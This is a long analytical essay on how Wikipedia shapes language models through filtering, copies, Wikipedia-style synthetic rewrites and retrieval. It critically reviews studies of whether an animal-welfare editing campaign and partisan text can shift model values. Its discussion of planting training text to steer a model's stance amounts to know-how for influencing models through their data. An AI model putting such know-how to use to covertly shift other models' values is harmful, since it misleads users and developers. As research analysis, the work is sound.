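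A small share of all tokens can still be a large share of the tokens about one subject. Code, maths and reasoning make up 31% of the first stage of training for Soofi S, and none of that data describes a village in Croatia or a little-known physicist. On subjects like these, a Wikipedia article and its copies may be most of what a model learns from. A source that makes up 0.04% of a corpus could therefore affect salience, though whether a handful of edits could do so when diluted that much is a separate question.

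### Filters that looked for pages like Wikipedia

Much of the web is spam, menus and repeated legal notices, so developers filter it before training. GPT-3's developers kept pages that resembled a set of reference texts, including Wikipedia. The filter and other cleaning cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

Touvron and colleagues used Wikipedia to filter LLaMA's web text in two ways. According to *Dolma*, the first filter scored text by its similarity to Wikipedia. The second was a classifier trained to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from randomly chosen pages, and they discarded pages it did not label as likely references. The remaining web pages made up 67% of LLaMA's training, about fifteen times Wikipedia's own share. Editors' choices of sources therefore affected most of the corpus, but only through page features that a simple classifier could detect.

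In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested which texts such a filter rates highly. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description, training a classifier to distinguish a sample of Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from a random sample of the web. The classifier gives any new text a probability of being "high quality". They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which they could match to census data about each school's area.

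In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

Articles from schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher, but each effect was modest. The average score rose by one point for each doubling of local home values, or for each 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. All the school and area characteristics together explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

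Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the filter's scores for 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as accurate and its scores for 7,700 articles from outlets they rate as inaccurate. An unreliable outlet can write in the same impersonal register as a reliable one. So the filter carried over a preference for certain subjects and a certain style, but nothing like the verifiability rule.

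This is good evidence about the filter but weaker evidence about Wikipedia, because Wikipedia supplied only a third of the classifier's positive examples. The books and web articles may account for much of what the classifier learned. Gururangan and colleagues also did not train a language model on the filtered text to see whether the filter's preferences carried over.

Recent filters mostly use a different standard. The positive examples for Olmo 3's filter came from four collections. One contains answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and the other three consist mainly of instructions or conversations with answers written by language models. Its standard for a good page is thus closer to a helpful chatbot's answer than to an encyclopedia article. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) uses a Portuguese corpus whose filter learned from 120,000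 documents that OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored for educational and scientific value. Wikipedia may still influence such filters indirectly, since the models that wrote the answers or gave the scores had almost certainly trained on it, but none of these projects measured that influence.

### Copies and paraphrases

Other websites republish Wikipedia's articles, as its licence allows, and journalists, students and bloggers paraphrase them. A web crawl collects all of this. A model can therefore learn from an article even if its developers leave Wikipedia itself out of the training data.

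Developers remove a lot of repeated text. Olmo 3's developers started deduplication with 38.7 billion web documents and deleted exact duplicates, which left 12.8 billion. They then compared the remaining pages and kept only the most recent of any that were nearly identical. Finally, they cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which left 9.7 billion documents. But the process is designed to leave at least one copy of everything, and it doesn't remove good paraphrases.

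A verbatim copy keeps everything in the article, including its style. A paraphrase is more likely to keep the facts and the choice of subject than the style. Both style and content could plausibly reach models this way, but this route is the least well measured, because none of these recipes includes an estimate of how much web text derives from Wikipedia.

### Web pages rewritten as encyclopedia articles

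Developers now also have language models rewrite web pages before training on them. For *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), researchers asked a model from the French company Mistral to paraphrase paragraphs from a web crawl "in high-quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia". The other three styles they requested were very simple language, terse and obscure language, and questions with answers. They then trained new models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text.

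Prompting models to rephrase training text in the style of Wikipedia has become common. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) defines high-quality rephrasing as imitating sources like Wikipedia. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) lists a Wikipedia paraphrase among five established prompts that NVIDIA researchers had used. The Portuguese project also used a prompt for Wikipedia's style. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) goes further, with a prompt to turn the source text into a full article in the English of Wikipedia, "regardless of its original content or formatting".

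If a blogger writes, "I can't believe they drowned our valley for this useless dam," a rewriting model might turn this into "The dam has been criticised for flooding the valley and for its limited usefulness." The new sentence sounds like Wikipedia, but it no longer shows that the critic was one angry resident, and no editor has looked for a source or considered how much space the complaint deserves. The prompts specify Wikipedia's English but not its rules. The facts and subjects still come from the original page, so this kind of rewriting mainly passes on Wikipedia's style.

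The amount of synthetic text in Wikipedia's style could be far larger than Wikipedia itself. In the first stage of Soofi S's training, one set of synthetic text based on high-quality web pages contributed 2.5 trillion tokens, or 10.9% of the total. Droste and colleagues list it by quality level, so the proportion in Wikipedia's style is unknown. Even 1% would be 25 billion tokens, nearly seven times the size of English Wikipedia. Another dataset made up 5.9% of the stage, counting five passes through it. It includes Wikipedia-style rewrites of encyclopedic content, along with synthetic maths and other material.

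The Olmo 3 team tested a set of NVIDIA's Wikipedia-style rewrites but left them out because models did worse with them than with natural web text. It kept NVIDIA's question-and-answer rewrites, which raised scores. A rewriting prompt shows only what style the developers asked for. Finding out whether that style survives into a finished assistant would require training models with and without the rewrites, putting both through the same post-training, and comparing how they write.

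Synthetic text made from Wikipedia's own articles is better tested. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's researchers extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and had a model turn each one into a question with an answer. They then added these questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training. Its score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, rose from 40.2 to 50.2. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the format, since part of the new material was also multiple-choice, but a ten-point gain is large enough that the model probably did learn or retain more facts.

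This method also involves a further selection. A date or a place makes a good short question, while a paragraph on why historians disagree doesn't. A developer could use such questions to teach a model much of what Wikipedia contains and very little of how it handles a dispute. (The Olmo 3 team's questions had a different purpose. They came with the passages that contained the answers, and they mainly improved reading comprehension.)

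### Looking things up

Many chatbots and search engines retrieve web pages while they compose an answer. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so it has no lasting effect on the model's dispositions, but it can change the answer a great deal. It also gives the model access to information newer than its training data. Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023 and its web crawl ends in December 2024, so neither contains anything about Elon Musk's gesture of January 2025. A system that looked up his Wikipedia biography that week would have found whichever wording was on the page at the time.

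*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) counted the sources cited in 7,583 of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. English Wikipedia received 4.39% of the 61,212 citations, second only to YouTube with 5.49%. A typical summary had eight citations, so Wikipedia's roughly 2,700 could have appeared in as many as 35% of the summaries.

AI search systems may rely on Wikipedia more. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises an audit in which Huang and colleagues put 11,000 real queries to five such systems. The systems cited Wikipedia more than any other site, and it was over-represented in the text of their answers.

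Retrieval clearly brings in facts. It probably also affects which subjects an answer covers, because a system can look up an article only if Wikipedia's editors have decided the subject deserves one. There is less reason to think it affects the assistant's writing style, since post-training has already shaped that. The citation counts are solid evidence that systems find and link to Wikipedia, but a link does not prove that a particular claim came from the page.

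*User First Intelligence* cites a study that found users clicked a link in an AI summary in only 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary. Most readers who get a fact from Wikipedia this way will never see the article's citations, or a banner warning that its neutrality is disputed.

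## Do edits to Wikipedia change what a model values?

A group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians adds material about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. Its members cite sources and follow Wikipedia's rules, but they choose what to add with a cause in mind. In June 2026, Brazilek and colleagues reported testing 125 of these edits, from 115 pages, on two small language models. They concluded that a small editing campaign can shape a model's values.

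Their experiments support the narrower claim that training on the edits makes a model better at predicting text about animal welfare and probably strengthens its association between particular companies and that subject. This is a change in salience, and they didn't measure whether the model became more sympathetic to animals. A second study from the same organisation did try to measure stance. It found that the wording of the training text matters, but its results don't clearly predict the effect of text written in Wikipedia's style.

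### The edits and the questions

A typical edit describes a restaurant group's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, with a date, and adds that a campaign group later criticised its slow progress. To test the edits, Brazilek and colleagues wrote 80 questions and search phrases about animal welfare, such as "Supermarket E cage free eggs", and 90 on other matters, such as "How many stores does Supermarket D have?" They replaced the real names with letters. Both sets mention the same companies and people. If the edits merely made a model more familiar with a supermarket, they should help the model about equally on both sets.

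The most direct way to measure a document's effect on a model is to train the model twice, once with the document and once without. Repeating this for hundreds of documents on a large model would take far too much compute, so researchers have developed data attribution methods that estimate the effect from a single model. Brazilek and colleagues used two of these methods, TrackStar and MAGIC.

### TrackStar

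Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced TrackStar. It relies on gradients. The gradient for a piece of text is a list of numbers, one per parameter, giving how much a small change in that parameter would change the model's penalty on the text. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one should help the model predict the other. TrackStar scores a document against a question as follows:

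1. Calculate the gradient for each of them.
2. Divide every entry by the usual size of that parameter's gradient, so that a few erratic parameters don't dominate.
3. Compress each list from billions of numbers to 65,536, using a random projection that roughly preserves the angles between lists.
4. Turn down the directions that all the questions have in common, such as those that only reflect their format.
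5. Scale each list to a length of 1, so that long documents don't score highly just for being long.
6. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products.

Suppose a model had only two parameters, and the question's final list was (0.6, 0.8). A section on caged hens with the list (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so training on it would push the model in almost the same direction as the question's list. A section on store locations with the list (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

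A passage can score high without containing the answer. Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its pretraining text. Keyword search put a passage that stated the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for keyword search's. For a question about where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed its answer, Addis Ababa, from the name.

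For the Wikipedia edits, Brazilek and colleagues found 31 pages that had both a clearly separate welfare section and another section of similar length, such as company history or store locations, which gave them 36 pairs. They ran TrackStar on these 72 sections with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For the welfare questions, 68% of the five top-scoring sections were welfare sections, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the other questions, the figure was 52%, not significantly different from chance.

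They interpret the 52% as evidence that the effect is specific to animal welfare. The result is slightly odd, though, because many of the general questions ask about store numbers, revenue and company history, which the control sections cover. A method that matched questions to sections by subject should have favoured the control sections. Perhaps TrackStar was mostly detecting the vocabulary of animal welfare, which nearly all of the welfare questions contain.

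Chang and colleagues originally used TrackStar to search text that their model had definitely trained on, but Brazilek and colleagues used it to score sections that Llama 3.1 may or may not have seen. The calculation works either way, so the 68% is an estimate of what training on the sections would do to the model. It doesn't establish that Meta's model learned anything from the campaign.

### MAGIC

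MAGIC is closer to the ideal of training the model twice. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training document a weight, *w*, which is 1 if the model trains on it as usual and 0 if the document is absent. If *f* is the trained model's penalty on a question, then the penalty without document *i* is approximately

*f*(without *i*) ≈ *f*(with everything) − ∂*f*/∂*wᵢ*

The last term is the slope of the penalty as the document's weight changes. If it is negative, giving the document more weight lowers the penalty, and removing it would raise the penalty. The hard part is calculating that slope through thousands of training steps, each of which depends on the one before. MAGIC does it by going backwards:

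1. Train the model once, with the documents in a fixed order, and save enough to reconstruct its state at every step.
2. At the end, calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would change the penalty on the question.
3. Go back one step. Calculate how much each document in that step contributed to the final penalty, and how a tiny change in the parameters just before the step would have carried through to the end.
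4. Continue to the first step, then add up each document's contributions.

To check the method, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1% of the text used to fine-tune a model with 2 billion parameters, and retrained the model each time. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model, usually on much less text.) MAGIC's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the real results, while the existing methods they compared did no better than guessing. The predictions get worse as more text is removed, because a slope is only accurate for small changes. MAGIC also covers only the training it traces, so applying it to a fine-tuning run doesn't show what the model learned in pretraining.

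Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller Meta model, on 118 passages from the edits and 118 random chunks of Wikipedia, and traced the influence of each document. They did this five times, with the documents in a different order each time. In all five runs, the ten most influential documents for the welfare questions were all edits. For the general questions, four to six of the top ten were edits, about what one would expect by chance.

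They describe the edits as having no effect on the general questions, which slightly overstates the result. The edits were significantly more influential than the random chunks in four of the five runs, but the difference was 6 to 30 times smaller than for the welfare questions.

MAGIC's calculations seem sound here. In each run, Brazilek and colleagues left out five subsets of the documents in turn and checked how well MAGIC ranked the effects. Their p-value, below 10⁻²³, looks far too small for five points, and one perfect ranking could be luck, since five items can be arranged in only 120 ways. But MAGIC's ranking was perfect in all ten runs.

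The comparison isn't very demanding. Half of the training text was about animal welfare and the other half was about random subjects, so we should expect the first half to be more useful for predicting questions about animal welfare, and according to MAGIC it was. A developer chooses between an article with the edit and the same article without it, so that is the comparison that matters for a real model. Brazilek and colleagues deliberately avoided using earlier versions of the articles as controls, because these share names and some subject matter with the edits and would have blurred the contrast.

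The questions have no answers attached either. The second study, *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026), explains that this kind of test measures how well the model predicts the words of the question. After training on a section about a restaurant's egg policy, the model gives a higher probability to "animal welfare" following the restaurant's name. This is good evidence that the model associates the two more strongly, but not that it holds a stance.

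The most consistently influential edits contained specific promises, dates and organisations, such as a supermarket's commitment to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. Scorecard ratings and politicians' brief position statements tended to rank lower. Editors who want a model to know about a company's record should probably describe it in detail, which the verifiability policy also encourages.

### Better prediction is not a change of values

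In their last experiment, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the 118 edits and another on the 118 random chunks, then measured each model's perplexity on both sets of text.

| Model | Perplexity on the edits | Perplexity on the random chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on the random chunks | 12.4 | 11.4 |

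The main result is that training on the edits cut perplexity on animal welfare text by 32%, from 12.4 to 8.4. Compared with the original model, the cut was 29%. In the abstract, Brazilek and colleagues call the test text "held-out", meaning that the model had not trained on it. But in the methods section they describe training on all 118 edits and then measuring how well the model predicted the same set, and they don't mention keeping any back. If the methods section is right, the test shows that a model gets better at predicting text it has just trained on.

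Even with properly held-out text, the experiment would reveal little about values, because training on almost any text improves a model's prediction of similar text. Training on random chunks of Wikipedia cut perplexity on random chunks by 26%, nearly as much as the edits did for their own subject, but this doesn't show that the model came to value those chunks. An article attacking animal welfare campaigners would very likely have lowered perplexity on the animal welfare text too, since it would use many of the same words.

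Brazilek and Dunn fine-tuned models on passages with and without moral language, and the moral passages seemed to have a strong effect on perplexity. When they rewrote the passages so that both versions contained nearly the same animal welfare vocabulary, the effect almost disappeared. They concluded that the models had learned the vocabulary rather than the stance.

*Value Drifts* (2025) offers a more useful way to define a model's values. The experimenter gives the model many questions that call for a judgment, for instance about immigration, and has each answer classified as supporting, neutral or opposing. The model's value on the topic is the average probability of each class:

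*v*(topic) = (average *p*(support), average *p*(neutral), average *p*(oppose))

Training on the edits would have changed a model's stance on banning cages for hens if it moved the model from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). But the model's perplexity could fall by 32% without any change in these numbers. Although their title includes the word "values", Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot says in conversation.

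One of the three authors, Alexa Gnauck, belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and the paper discloses its authors' ties to animal welfare organisations. These ties may help explain why they present the results as a case for cheap, effective advocacy, when a less invested reader would probably see a first step towards testing whether it works. The ties are no reason to distrust the numbers.

### How diluted are the edits in a large model?

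The edits made up half the documents in the fine-tuning runs, but would be a tiny part of any commercial model's training text. Brazilek and colleagues still estimate that the effect in a leading model would be only two to five times weaker than the one they measured, and that it is already present in such models.

Their calculation starts from a small model trained on about 1 trillion tokens and a large one trained on 15 trillion, a ratio of 15. They then assume that developers give Wikipedia three times its natural weight and also go through it three times, so they divide by nine:

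15 trillion ÷ (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

But The Pile's weight of three, which they cite, means three passes over Wikipedia, so they count those passes twice. Dividing by three gives a dilution of 5. With about 0.7 passes, as in Olmo 3, the dilution would be 21.

The starting point is a more serious problem, because Brazilek and colleagues measured the effect of the edits after fine-tuning on 236 passages, not within a trillion tokens of pretraining. If the 118 edits average 300 tokens each, they total 35,400 tokens. Even with nine passes, they would be about 0.000002% of 15 trillion tokens. They were about 50% of the fine-tuning text, if the random chunks were of similar length, so their share would fall by a factor of more than 20 million.

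That number isn't the true dilution either, because a document's effect doesn't shrink in proportion to its share of the training text. Text about algebra does little to overwrite what a model has learned about a restaurant's eggs, and few other documents may mention those eggs. A document's effect also depends on how much each training step changes the model. The true figure could therefore be far below 20 million, but nothing in these experiments shows that it is between two and five.

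Brazilek and colleagues add that news stories, trade publications and press releases contain the same information as the edits and would reinforce it. This is true, and the verifiability policy practically guarantees it, but it also means the model would have learned much of the information without the edits. An edit makes less difference when more text corroborates it. It should matter most when it takes an obscure fact from a source that developers don't have, such as a printed book, and other websites then copy that fact.

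Any particular model may also not have trained on the edits, because its copy of Wikipedia may predate them. Retrieval avoids this problem, and it may well be the more important route for anybody trying to influence answers about one supermarket.

### Which wording changes a model's stance?

To separate stance from vocabulary, Brazilek and Dunn wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages on 100 subjects, with each pair meant to differ in only one of ten features. To vary moral vocabulary, they wrote of a "moral duty" to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts in one passage and a "protocol" for freeing them in the other. To vary hedging, they described an animal as "possibly" trapped in one passage and as trapped in the other.

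For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a base model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it. Ten features, two versions of each, five random seeds and two models (Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B) made 200 fine-tuning runs.

They then tested each model on 50 questions with two ready-made answers. One answer reaches a conclusion in favour of animal welfare. The other admits that there is a welfare concern but decides that something else matters more, such as cost or personal choice. The two answers share nearly all of their welfare-related words, so a model can't favour one just because it contains "suffering". The score is

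average log *p*(each token of the pro-welfare answer) − average log *p*(each token of the other answer)

A positive score means the model assigns the pro-welfare answer the higher probability. The table shows the difference in score between training on passages with a feature and training on passages without it.

| Feature of the training text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
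| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluation | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

First-person narration, the tenth feature, made no significant difference to either model. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model picks up a position from text that asserts one, but only the scene from text that describes a scene.

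Before fine-tuning, both models preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions, with scores of +0.774 for Llama and +0.594 for Mistral. The experiment therefore mostly measured how much of an existing preference remained after fine-tuning. On Llama, even passages with high certainty lowered the score, to +0.688, and passages with low certainty lowered it further, to +0.496. Passages with moral vocabulary raised it to +0.891. Most of the fine-tuned Mistral models scored at or slightly above their starting point.

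A result of 48 out of 50 is suspiciously high. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a related base model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 10.2% on a test of animal compassion in which it had to write its own answers. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because base models are bad at answering questions. But a model's preference between two prepared answers is evidently a poor guide to what it will write.

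The sentence structure of the answers may explain part of the preference. Brazilek and Dunn say that the pro-welfare answers tend to be slightly more declarative, while the alternatives contain more concessions. A model would get a high score if it merely assigned a higher probability to "X is harmful, so Y is wrong" than to "X is harmful, but Y is acceptable". Fine-tuning it on assertive passages could raise the score further by making assertive sentences more likely, without changing its view of animals. This is more of a concern for certainty and hedging than for moral vocabulary.

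Some pairs also differ in more than wording. The partner of the "moral duty" passage says that trapped animals increase "obstruction and contamination risk", which is a different reason for caring about them. In the pair on severe harm, one animal is bleeding and the other is unhurt. An editor who replaced the first version with the second would change the facts as well as the tone.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Brazilek and Dunn repeated each run with five random seeds but used the same 100 passages every time. Their p-values therefore show that these passages would probably have the same effect again, but not whether 100 moralising passages by a different writer would. Mistral's result for moral vocabulary was barely significant (p = 0.049), and they tested ten features without reporting a correction for multiple comparisons.

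The results for hedging and concrete detail are the most persuasive because they were similar in both models. The claim that moral and evaluative wording strengthens a model's stance is plausible, but the effects were less than half as big on the larger model as on the smaller one.

### What this suggests about neutral prose

Nobody has run this experiment on encyclopedia articles, so applying its results to Wikipedia is an inference. Under NPOV, editors state undisputed facts flatly, which would strengthen whatever stance the facts suggest. They also avoid moral and evaluative words, which would weaken it. They rarely include sensory details such as the feel of cold steel, and if Brazilek and Dunn are right about concrete detail, leaving it out should help preserve a stance.

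Bayer and Bri (2026), in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, reproduce two real Wikipedia edits that were meant to make the text more neutral but had opposing effects. In one, an editor removed an evaluation by deleting the word "noted" from a description of a photographer. In the other, an editor made a doubtful claim more certain by changing "can treat" to "treats" in a statement about a herbal medicine clinic and certain conditions.

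A rough sum shows how little the results settle. Compare a passage that is unhedged, abstract, and free of moral and evaluative words with one that is the opposite in all four respects. Adding up the effects from the table gives:

- Llama: 0.142 + 0.064 − 0.174 − 0.164 = −0.132
- Mistral: 0.095 + 0.072 − 0.073 − 0.039 = +0.055

If the effects of the individual features add up, encyclopedic style would slightly weaken the pro-welfare preference in one model and slightly strengthen it in the other. Brazilek and Dunn tested each feature separately, so there is no good reason to think the effects do add up. Still, the sum is a reason not to assume that neutral wording produces a neutral or indifferent model.

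None of the ten features covers the most typical kind of sentence in a Wikipedia controversy section, such as "Animal welfare groups called the practice cruel." This sentence contains a moral word and expresses no doubt, but it asserts only what the groups said. A model might learn from it that the practice is cruel, or that animal welfare groups say such things. Because NPOV relies heavily on attribution, this is the biggest gap in the evidence about NPOV's effect on stance.

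There is better evidence that dry prose can change a model's answers when its content is one-sided. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained an 8-billion-parameter model on roughly 2,500 synthetic documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents never told the reader to care about animals. They claimed that attention to welfare leads to better results, and that well-trained AI systems naturally develop empathy for other creatures. The model then scored 76.8% on the compassion test, writing its own answers, compared with 40.4% for a model trained on compassionate answers to questions. (The comparison is uneven, because the first model trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens.)

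These documents broke nearly every Wikipedia rule except those about tone. If they are any guide, the choice of what to include may affect a model's stance more than moral wording does, and campaigners who follow the rules on wording still have a lot of freedom in that choice. But the documents also linked compassion to the AI assistant itself, which an edit about a supermarket doesn't do.

The effect nearly disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training, when the two models scored 52.2% and 51.7%. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that how well the effect lasts depends on the kind of training that follows. A model that had received similar compassion training scored 60.2%. Its score fell to 35.7% after further training on general helpful answers, but was 65.2% after training on computer code instead, which was not a significant change. The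 helpfulness-trained model also did worse on a broader test of moral reasoning in English, so some of the loss may come from poorer answers in general and not from reduced concern for animals. All of these documents were concentrated in a short stage of training shortly before the tests, so a handful of Wikipedia edits scattered through pretraining would start with a much weaker effect.

A better experiment would vary the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) showed that this is feasible by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding more documents about good behaviour cut a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and the effects were weaker but still present after post-training.

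The same design could test Wikipedia edits. Researchers would pretrain one model on the unedited articles and another on the edited versions. Further models would get the same facts with moral judgments added, attributed to critics in one version and stated in the encyclopedia's own voice in another. Each version should appear at a realistic share of the corpus and at several much higher ones, to show how quickly the effect fades with dilution. After identical post-training, the researchers would ask about recipes, pets and companies that the edits never mention, and record how often each model brings up animal welfare unprompted and which side it takes. If the edits only make animals more salient, the model will mention them more often without favouring them more. If asserting a judgment changes a model's stance, the version in the encyclopedia's own voice should have a clearly larger effect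 than the attributed one.

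## Do models' political leanings come from Wikipedia, and does later training keep them?

Most studies of chatbots' politics find left-leaning answers, and English Wikipedia's coverage of prominent American politicians also leans mildly left. Nearly every chatbot has trained on Wikipedia, so it may contribute to the lean, but how much is unknown. Other web text leans left too, including a large corpus whose developers blocked Wikipedia, so a model could pick up the lean without it. Post-training then changes a model's stances quickly and, depending on the method, can preserve, exaggerate or reverse its earlier lean.

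### Similar associations and a possible shared cause

After studying Wikipedia's articles, Rozado compared Wikipedia with OpenAI's models using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. He made one set from all of English Wikipedia, using an older and much simpler method than a language model, and obtained a second set from OpenAI. In each set, he measured how close the names of politicians, journalists and institutions were to 878 positive words and 878 negative ones.

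In the Wikipedia embeddings, left-leaning names were typically closer to the positive words and right-leaning names to the negative ones. Rozado reports a mild to moderate correlation between the strength of these associations in Wikipedia's embeddings and in OpenAI's. He thinks the most likely explanation is that Wikipedia influenced the models. His copy of Wikipedia dates from October 2022, before language models could have written much of it, and OpenAI is known to have trained earlier models on the encyclopedia.

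This rules out influence in the opposite direction fairly well, but it doesn't rule out a shared cause, as Rozado acknowledges. Suppose newspapers report a senator's scandal. Wikipedia's editors cite the reports, as the rules require, and OpenAI trains its models on the same reports and on thousands of web pages about them. The senator's name will then have negative associations in both places, even if OpenAI never used Wikipedia. If the associations in the press had a correlation of 0.7 with those in Wikipedia and 0.7 with those in OpenAI's models, and nothing else linked the two, we would expect a correlation between them of

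0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

So a moderate correlation could arise even if Wikipedia had no direct influence on OpenAI's embeddings. A better test would add a third set of embeddings, made only from newspapers, and check whether Wikipedia's associations still helped predict OpenAI's after controlling for the newspapers'.

There is more evidence that models have such associations. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found that models attributed more positive sentiment to left-libertarian politicians and more negative sentiment to right-authoritarian ones. The pattern held across languages and was stronger in larger models. This creates a problem for the first half of Rozado's report, in which OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo judged the sentiment of Wikipedia's paragraphs. If that model had the same tendency, some of the gap he found in Wikipedia came from the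 judge. (His comparison of embeddings didn't use one.)

Rozado also notes that base models seem to have weak political preferences when researchers give them questionnaires, while finished assistants have strong ones. This is puzzling if the lean comes mainly from pretraining, because the base model should then already have it. The base model may have a lean that the questionnaires miss, since base models are bad at answering them and a weak result could just mean that many answers were useless.

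### Partisan text can move a model

An experiment avoids the problem of shared causes, because the researcher decides what the model trains on. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) assembled six text collections of similar size: left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, and Reddit text with the same three leanings. They continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each collection.

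They then gave each model the political compass test, which has 62 statements such as "Mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers." The answers produce an economic score and a social score, both from −10 to 10. Higher economic scores are more right-wing, and higher social scores are more conservative. Left-wing text generally moved the models left, and right-wing text generally moved them right. The most dramatic change was in RoBERTa's social score, which fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts.

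Most of the other shifts were small. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, compared with 0.64 for news. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the model towards the extremes. If news with a clear slant moves a small model by less than a point on a 20-point scale, an encyclopedia with a milder slant, mixed into trillions of tokens of other text, would probably shift a model less. But Wikipedia wasn't one of the six collections, and RoBERTa is tiny by current standards.

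Feng and colleagues also tested 14 families and versions of existing models. Google's BERT and its relatives (including RoBERTa) were more socially conservative than OpenAI's GPT models, and Feng and colleagues suggest that the older books in the BERT models' training data may be one reason. But Google trained the original BERT on only about 0.8 billion words of books, compared with 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. If Wikipedia were a strong source of liberal views, a model that got three-quarters of its text from it should not have ended up on the conservative side. This is weak evidence, because BERT's relatives also trained on other text, and because the BERT models had to fill in a missing word ("I ___ with this statement") while the GPT models wrote a reply.

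Other kinds of partisan text have similar effects. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) found that models fine-tuned on tweets by American partisans took on the "us versus them" biases in those tweets.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of Wikipedia. The researchers matched 52,304 political articles in Wikipedia with articles on the same subjects in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. They fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen3 model on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions, at both 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. They then measured how often each model adopted a user's position in a political debate and how much this depended on the user's politics.

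The effect of the user's politics differed significantly between the Wikipedia and Grokipedia copies at both sizes (p = 0.001). Both copies had trained on the same list of subjects, so the difference must come from what the two encyclopedias wrote about them. This is good evidence that an encyclopedia's treatment of politics can affect a model's behaviour. However, the difference could be due to Wikipedia, Grokipedia or both. Willingness to be persuaded by a left-wing or right-wing user is also not quite the same as a stance. And the training data was concentrated, with 165 to 172 million tokens of only political articles.

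### How much training text leans left?

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined models' training data in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They chose three models trained on largely separate data: Olmo 3, Falcon2-11B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Pythia-12B, which was trained on The Pile. They drew random samples of 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main corpus and 200,000 from most of the other corpora, leaving out code and maths, and then removed text that wasn't in English.

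Two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left, right or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's left or right label was kept. If one label was left and the other right, Gemma's was kept. Most documents had no political content and counted as neutral.

| Dataset | Training stage | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
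| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

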